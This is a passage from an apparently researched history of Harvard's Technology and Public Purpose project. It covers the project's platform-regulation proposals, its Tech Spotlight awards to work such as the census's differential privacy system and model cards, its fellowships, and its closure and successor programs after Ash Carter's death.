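The authors mainly demanded disclosure. Companies know how their products affect users but treat that knowledge as proprietary. Meta, for example, tested removing news from its platforms in Canada and refused to publish the results. Outside researchers often have to ask people how long they spend online and what they see there, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. For instance, a depressed teenager may use social media more because of the depression. The authors pointed out that banks, drug makers, food producers and listed companies all have to disclose information about their risks.

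Disclosure would make it possible to measure harms consistently. Experts from companies and civil society could then write standards and revise them as the technology changed, and Congress would eventually turn the standards into law. Amritha Jayanti, the project's associate director, had argued for this route that April in *To Break the Standstill of Social Media Governance, We Need Industry Standards*. This approach fitted the project's belief in combining regulation with self-governance and did not require waiting for Congress.

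The favorite precedent was the United States Pharmacopeia, a set of standards for medicines that dates from 1820. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 gave it legal force. This precedent is weaker support than it seems, because the public waited 86 years for enforcement, and Carter himself doubted that digital technology would allow even a few decades. The founders of the Pharmacopeia were also physicians, not drug manufacturers. Their example suggests that independent professionals can write good standards, but it is little evidence that companies will write standards for themselves.

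The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, in which advertisers and platforms worked on standards for online advertising, was one of the voluntary efforts the authors found promising. It closed in August 2024, days after X, formerly Twitter, filed an antitrust suit against the trade body behind it.

### The blueprint for a new agency

A week after the final report, the project published *The Blueprint for a New Government Agency* (2023), by John Schultz and four colleagues. The paper begins by noting that the head of a platform might be willing to adopt a costly safety standard but fear losing business to rivals that ignore it. If a government agency punishes platforms that break the standard, they can all adopt it without that fear.

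The authors compared a new, independent agency with a cheaper option, which was to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more staff or powers. They set out several objections to the new agency:

- **Politics:** Congress would have to create it, and many Republicans opposed new regulation. In a 2022 Pew survey, only 44% of Americans wanted more regulation of big technology companies.
- **Cost and delay:** The FTC's budget was $430 million, and a new agency might need a similar amount. It would also take time to set up.
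- **Scope:** Almost every industry now uses digital technology, and existing regulators already have relevant expertise. Transport investigators, for example, had handled a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car.

They answered that the FTC was overburdened, specialized in antitrust and moved too slowly. While the FTC pursued Facebook in court, the company changed its name, algorithms and rules on political advertising. The new agency would have its own technical experts and would support existing regulators instead of replacing them. These are good reasons to want a new agency, but they don't show how to get one through Congress. They conceded that the FTC could create a new team by a simple majority vote of its commissioners, and that the FTC itself had grown out of a small bureau in the Commerce Department. They rejected this gradual route because they thought the harms were too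 urgent, but it is the faster route if Congress refuses to act.

They also recommended a bipartisan commission rather than a single director, since it would provide continuity and resist political pressure. They accepted that it might be slow or deadlocked, but said only that "proper mechanisms" could deal with this. President Trump's dismissal of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 suggests that a commission is less protected from political pressure than they hoped. The enforcement section compared the tools of seven agencies, from warning letters to criminal prosecution, but one sentence in the published version contains three unfinished examples.

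In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three proposals in Congress that would each create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. These regulators would be less independent than the blueprint's agency, but they could block a dangerous AI model, whereas the blueprint's agency would mainly enforce standards for consumer platforms.

There is good evidence that people in Congress heard from the project, but none that it changed a law or a vote. Manley testified, and Carter spoke to congressional staff at a workshop in August 2019. Future Congress' *Key Readings and Other Resources* lists the 2019 report, so other reformers noticed it. The blueprint cites a bill by Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch for a digital platform commission, but according to the Belfer Center they proposed it in May 2023, before the blueprint appeared. The factsheets may have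 helped more than anyone can trace, because staff rarely say which briefings they read before a hearing.

### How the Tech Spotlight chose its winners

The Tech Spotlight was for people who built or promoted responsible technology. The Belfer Center's *Tech Spotlight Casebook 2020* (2020) sets out how the first round worked:

1. Nominations opened in the fall of 2019 for work on digital technology, biotechnology or the future of jobs.
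2. The project's researchers checked each eligible entry through desk research and phone interviews.
3. They scored it for alignment (whether it reduced harm and protected values such as privacy and inclusion), impact and innovativeness.
4. The top 20% went to outside reviewers with relevant expertise.
5. A selection committee chose the winners from the entries that the reviewers approved.

The 3 recipients and 12 runners-up were chosen from more than 200 nominees across 18 countries. The recipients were Google's model cards; the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guide to stem cell trials; and Spotlight, a search tool from the nonprofit Thorn that helps police find child victims of sex trafficking. Thorn's chief executive told the Belfer Center that the tool had helped identify nearly 15,000 children in four years.

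The Belfer Center's *Tech Spotlight Casebook* (2021) covers the second round, which had four recipients and 13 runners-up. The Census Bureau won for its privacy system and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) for its campaign to give communities control over police surveillance. The other recipients were Cloudflare's Project Galileo, which gives public-interest groups free protection from cyberattacks, and Mozilla's privacy guide for shoppers. Committee members could not vote on nominees they had ties to, and one member, Kade Crockford, was from the ACLU's Massachusetts branch.

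### The census and differential privacy

The Census Bureau must publish detailed statistics while keeping each person's answers secret. Its researchers tested its protections by trying to identify people from the published results of the 2010 census. They reconstructed individual records and matched them with commercial databases that contained names. According to the 2021 casebook, they correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population, and would have identified 179 million with better commercial data.

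For 2020 the bureau therefore used differential privacy, which adds random errors, or "noise", to the statistics. The aim is to make the results almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Suppose that the datasets D and D′ differ by one person's record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

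The number ε controls the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.5, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 65%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. For a simple count, one standard method adds an error that averages 1/ε, or two people when ε is 0.5. That hardly matters in a county of 100,000, but it is a fifth of the population of a block with ten residents. The bureau's method was more elaborate but involved the same trade-off.

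The system was innovative, but the project honored it in the spring of 2021, before the bureau had used it to release any 2020 results, so the committee could not yet know its impact. That June the bureau set ε at 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts. At that level the formal limit is a factor of about 300 million, so the definition guarantees very little by itself, although a real attacker might learn much less than the limit allows. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper (2022) argued that chance would produce most of the original attack's matches.

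### Model cards, and what an award can show

A model card is a short document that explains what an AI model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. Its most important feature is that it reports test results separately for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues at Google and elsewhere proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019).

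Suppose developers test a face recognition system on 1,000 people, and it makes 18 mistakes among the 900 people in one group and 32 among the 100 in another. Its error rate is 5% overall, but 2% for the first group and 32% for the second. A buyer who saw only the overall rate would not know that the system was unfit for use on the second group. Mitchell gave a similar reason for the cards when she accepted the award, citing systems that disproportionately misidentified Black women in criminal searches.

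The award to Google was for this one tool and revealed little about the company as a whole. Gebru left by the end of 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and said that Google had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, four months after the award ceremony, saying that she had broken its code of conduct. Cloudflare protected human rights groups through Project Galileo, but until September 2022 it also provided security services to Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment campaigns.

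An award of this kind can show that informed people examined a product and thought others should copy it. It would have been more informative if the project had gone back to the winners after a few years. The award also recognized work from outside big companies. The first round's runners-up included Gender Shades, a study that exposed racial and gender bias in commercial face analysis software, including IBM's.

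Model cards were a good choice as an idea for others to copy. They became standard on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, though many developers fill them in poorly. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that developers completed the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Buyers most need the sections on limitations and evaluation.

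The leading AI companies now publish much longer "system cards" that also cover dangerous abilities and attempts to evade human control. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Even Google, which won the award, has not always published promptly. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later.

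## Training fellows, and the project's closure after Carter's death

Fellowships were the project's main way of helping a new generation of leaders "carry the torch", in the words of the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Summit 2023* (2023). From 2020 to 2023 the project brought three groups of practitioners to Harvard and appointed others who contributed while staying in their existing jobs.

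### How the fellowships worked

Resident fellows spent nine or ten months at Harvard on their own research project. Applicants could come from any discipline if they had shown an interest in technology and public purpose, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship* (2022). They applied through the Belfer Center's common application round, which ran from October 1 to December 1 for the following academic year (Belfer Center, 2021). Donahue (2021) wrote in *Harvard Fellowship Applications Open* that the center would make a conscious effort to identify candidates from underrepresented groups. It is unclear how the project ranked applicants or how many it turned away.

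The fellows met often to discuss their work and presented the results in a week-long showcase. The Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship Recap* (2021) lists what the first group produced. Clare Bayley found that only two big Western social media platforms allowed any nudity or sexual material. Devin Gladden argued that drivers should know when they are sharing the road with a self-driving test vehicle. Mark Lerner wrote that hiring in-house technical talent might be a "silver bullet" for the federal government's technology problems, although the project's creed was that there were no silver bullets. Liz Sisson wrote a playbook to help venture capitalists and startups prevent harm, for use alongside their normal checks. Her playbook came closest to addressing Carter's worry about fast venture money in biotechnology, but investors did not have to follow it.

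Non-resident fellows kept their jobs and contributed their expertise to the project's research and events. The Belfer Center's *Senior Tech Leaders Join Harvard Kennedy School’s Technology and Public Purpose Project* named eight for 2020–21, at least six of whom had held technology posts in the Obama administration, where Carter had been defense secretary. One was DJ Patil, the first US chief data scientist, who had received a Pentagon medal from Carter. The next year's appointments were more varied and included a journalist, a pathologist and a former head of responsible AI at Facebook.

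| Academic year | Resident fellows | Non-resident fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 7 | 8 |
| 2021–22 | 6 (the announcement said 7) | 12 (9 at first) |
| 2022–23 | 4 (the announcement named 5) | 9 |

The counts of fellows are inconsistent. The Belfer Center's *Announcing 2021-2022 Class of TAPP Fellows* announced seven residents but named only six, and the center's annual report for that year also gave six. *Announcing the 2022-2023 Class of Technology and Public Purpose Fellows* named five, but the annual report gave four. The fifth, Kevin Parker, was not on the program of the 2023 summit, where the other four spoke. He may have left early or never started.

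The non-resident group grew during 2021–22. The Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School’s Technology and Public Purpose Project Welcomes New Non-Resident Fellows* listed nine people, and its *Harvard Kennedy School’s Technology and Public Purpose Project 21-22 Class* later listed twelve. By the lower counts, 17 people completed or at least began a residency in three years. That is few people for a project that hoped to shape a generation, so its influence depended on who those residents were and what they did next.

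### What the fellows did, and what they would have done anyway

The non-resident fellows for 2021–22 included Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Karen Hao. Quiñonero Candela had built Facebook's applied machine learning team and then led the technical side of its work on responsible AI until September 2021. Hao, the senior AI editor of *MIT Technology Review*, had made him the central figure in a March 2021 article about the company. After a nine-month investigation, she reported that Facebook had failed to prioritize studying and reducing the way its algorithms spread misinformation and extremism. Her findings were cited at a congressional hearing two weeks later.

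The project appointed both of them within the year, in keeping with Carter's wish to bring together people who would not otherwise talk. It is unclear whether they worked together as fellows. Quiñonero Candela later joined OpenAI, where he led the team that prepares for catastrophic risks from its models before moving to recruiting in 2025. That year Hao published *Empire of AI*, a critical book about the company. Neither career depended on the fellowship. Quiñonero Candela's years at Facebook better explain his job at OpenAI, and Hao was already reporting on OpenAI before her appointment.

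Afua Bruce was also well established when the project appointed her. She had been a software engineer at IBM, worked at the FBI and run the White House's National Science and Technology Council. She was then in charge of programs at DataKind, a nonprofit that applies data science and AI to social problems. In 2022 she and Amy Sample Ward published *The Tech That Comes Next*, about how nonprofits, funders and technologists can build technology with the communities that will use it. The book suited the project's aims, but she had probably begun it before her appointment, since it came out so soon afterward.

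Doug Calidas's teaching at Harvard is easier to credit to the project. While he was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, he led a six-session study group on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing and expands public research. Students could learn about the law from someone who had been working in the Senate as it passed. Calidas left the Senate for a consulting firm in January 2023 and later joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress for safeguards on AI. His Senate experience qualified him for that work, though the fellowship may have helped interest him in technology.

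Sarah Hubbard, who had managed AI and other products at Apple and Microsoft, was a resident fellow in 2022–23 and studied how American policy should treat decentralized autonomous organizations. Members typically hold digital tokens that carry votes, and software on a blockchain can carry out their decisions. At the project's 2023 summit, she and a panel of technologists and lawyers discussed whether these organizations could give people more power over the online services they use. One difficulty is that members with more tokens usually get more votes, so a few large holders can outvote everyone else.

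Hubbard then stayed at the Kennedy School to work on technology and democracy, including AI, at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. The project was probably one of several influences on this move. During the same year, she held a second Harvard fellowship in an initiative led by Danielle Allen, who also leads the lab. She was already interested in policy, having worked at the White House science office before Harvard.

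Among the residents, Aviv Ovadya produced one of the ideas most relevant to AI. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, which the Belfer Center published in 2022, he proposed that the algorithms that choose what people see online should favor posts that appeal across social divides. Suppose there are two camps of 100 people each, and one post pleases 90 people in one camp and 10 in the other, while a second post pleases 45 in each. Ranking by total approval puts the first post on top, by 100 to 90, but ranking by approval in the less enthusiastic camp puts the second first, by 45 to 10.

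Twitter was developing a similar rule at about the same time for the fact-checking notes that users add to posts, so the method did not depend on Ovadya's fellowship. But he named the general idea in his paper and argued for using it more widely, and the residency gave him time to write it. A bridging algorithm can still favor a comforting falsehood over an unwelcome truth, because it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

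The fellowship's clearest results are the papers, the playbook and the teaching. Its effect on careers is much harder to establish, because the project chose people who were already doing this kind of work. Leisel Bogan, a resident in 2021–22, came from TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. She was working at TechCongress in 2023, having either stayed or returned. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Without that comparison, the fellows' later success is mainly evidence that the project selected talented people.

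### From Carter's death to the closure

In September 2022 Carter hosted a remote conversation between Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and students at the Kennedy School. He died suddenly on October 24, at 68. According to the Belfer Center, he taught until his last day.

Two colleagues, Venky Narayanamurti and Eric Rosenbach, took over as the project's faculty directors in November. Narayanamurti was a physicist and a former dean of Harvard's engineering school. Rosenbach, Carter's former chief of staff, was also running the Belfer Center. In its annual report, the project promised to carry Carter's "mission and vision of the project forward" and set priorities for 2023, including closer work with policymakers and research on digital platforms and the CHIPS and Science Act. These plans gave no sign that the project would close within months.

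On May 5, 2023, more than 175 people from industry, universities, government and civil society attended the Technology and Public Purpose Summit at a hotel in Harvard Square. Carter's widow, Stephanie Carter, gave the keynote and recalled that he had wanted more people to get the benefits of technology without the harm. The opening panel discussed whether officials needed to use tools such as GPT-4 in public services in order to understand them.

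The resident fellows presented their year's work. Luca Giani and Robert Langer, a co-founder of Moderna, described how patents, funding and federal policy hold back the search for Alzheimer's drugs. Helena Rong asked how blockchain could build trust between people instead of replacing it. Conrad Kramer walked through buying solar panels for a house to show where better software would help. Amritha Jayanti, the project's associate director, ended her Belfer Center report on the day by promising Carter "to carry the torch forward".

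But the Belfer Center's *Passing the Reins* (2023), in the same spring newsletter, announced that Meghan O'Sullivan, a specialist in the geopolitics of energy, would become the center's director on July 1. Rosenbach, who was responsible for Carter's project, said that he looked forward to teaching more and to running a different project, on American security strategy for emerging technology.

The project published its last major reports, on the governance of digital platforms, in July. The Belfer Center then wrote in its annual report for 2023 that the project was "no longer active" as of that summer, without giving a reason. It also said in the report that the project had welcomed a new cohort of fellows in 2023, but this probably refers to the fellows who arrived the previous fall.

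The dates suggest that the project closed mainly for lack of a leader. Carter had founded it and drawn many of its fellows from his own circle. In 2023, before he added his new program, Rosenbach was also the faculty lead of four other Belfer projects, on cyber conflict, Europe, diplomacy and Korea. By the end, the center listed him as the project's only faculty director, so once he moved on, a new leader would have had to take over a project that someone else had started.

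A change of priorities may also have contributed. O'Sullivan wrote in the 2023 report that the center would increasingly concentrate on great power competition, technology and geopolitics, and the energy transition. Carter's work on social media, privacy and jobs fitted this plan poorly. But she also promised to continue some work outside those areas, and Rosenbach had announced his plans before she took over. Money may have been a factor too, but no one outside the center can assess this because the project's funders are unknown.

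### The Ash Carter Exchange

Four days after the summit, the Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security, a much more military gathering, brought together officials, companies and scientists. O'Brien reported in *DAF senior leaders offer dialogue on defense innovation amid strategic competition* that the secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, and its chief of staff, General CQ Brown, took part.

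Stephanie Carter organized the event with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national competitiveness that Eric Schmidt chairs. The next spring they held the Exchange alongside a new AI trade fair, as SCSP announced in *The Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security*. According to SCSP, the Exchange moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 2024 and returned to Washington in June 2025 for its fourth meeting.

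The Exchange continues Carter's effort to bring the Pentagon and the technology industry closer together, but it has less to do with his concern for how technology affects consumers and workers. Content Engine's *Exiger Partners with SCSP's AI+ Expo*, advance publicity for 2026, called it simply "The Exchange", though SCSP still credits Carter as its inspiration.

### Later technology programs at the Belfer Center

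Rosenbach launched the Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program in the summer of 2023. It covers AI, autonomous systems, space, digital currencies and synthetic biology. The Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy* also tasks it with improving how governments carry out their strategies, since good plans often fail in execution. The program produced 13 publications in its first months and took charge of a ten-month fellowship for military and intelligence officers. The Belfer Center said the program took over the issues of the center's Defense Project, and did not present it as a continuation of Carter's technology project.

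The Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy, which began in September 2024, has a stronger claim to be the successor. The Belfer Center (2024) set it up to study technology and geopolitics and to train leaders who understand both technology and policy. At the launch, Stephanie Carter said that it would "pick up the thread of work" from the last years of her husband's life. The Belfer Center's *Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship* also describes the program as following on Carter's legacy. But neither she nor the center named the TAPP Project, and the program was also tied to the new dean's plans. Mao and Patel, in *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology*, called it the first major step in Jeremy Weinstein's plan to expand the school's work on technology.

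The program's director, Michael McQuade, had served on the Defense Innovation Board, which Carter created. In the Belfer Center's *A Conversation with Michael McQuade*, he raised a problem that had also troubled Carter. He said people can judge whether a language model has answered a question correctly, but it was not yet clear whether they could confidently explain how it reached the answer. He thought testing methods were falling behind the technology, and asked what engineers would have to build into AI systems so that others could verify them.

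The new fellowship began with doctoral students and recent PhDs rather than the practitioners Carter's project had recruited. It has offered stipends of up to about $70,000 for doctoral students and $80,000 for recent PhDs. Two of the first six fellows worked on AI. Anka Reuel studied technical and governance solutions for developing and using it responsibly, and Anatoly Levshin studied its use in diplomatic and security decisions.

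In April 2026 the program moved closer to Carter's model. The Belfer Center (2026) invited senior technologists from private companies to become Nova Fellows, who would work part-time at Harvard, mentor students and perhaps write a primer or policy proposal. By then, AI governance was one of the program's main subjects. O'Sullivan said that private companies now drive the development of transformative technologies, so the center needed to hear from them as well as from scholars and officials. Carter had made much the same argument in 2018. The arrangement also brings back an old problem, because a technologist who still works for a company may know its products well but be reluctant to recommend rules that would hurt it.

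That July, the Belfer Center's *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall Named Inaugural Ashton B. Carter Visiting Professor* (2026) announced a Kennedy School post, named for Carter, for public servants who would teach and mentor students. Sherwood-Randall, a friend of Carter's for more than three decades, had been President Biden's homeland security adviser. The donors were the Belfer family, nearly 90 of Carter's former students, colleagues and friends, and two companies, Delta Air Lines and GE Aerospace. Carter had sat on the boards of Delta and of General Electric, which became GE Aerospace. The professorship continues his work of preparing people for public service, but its stated subject is national and international security rather than the public purpose of technology.
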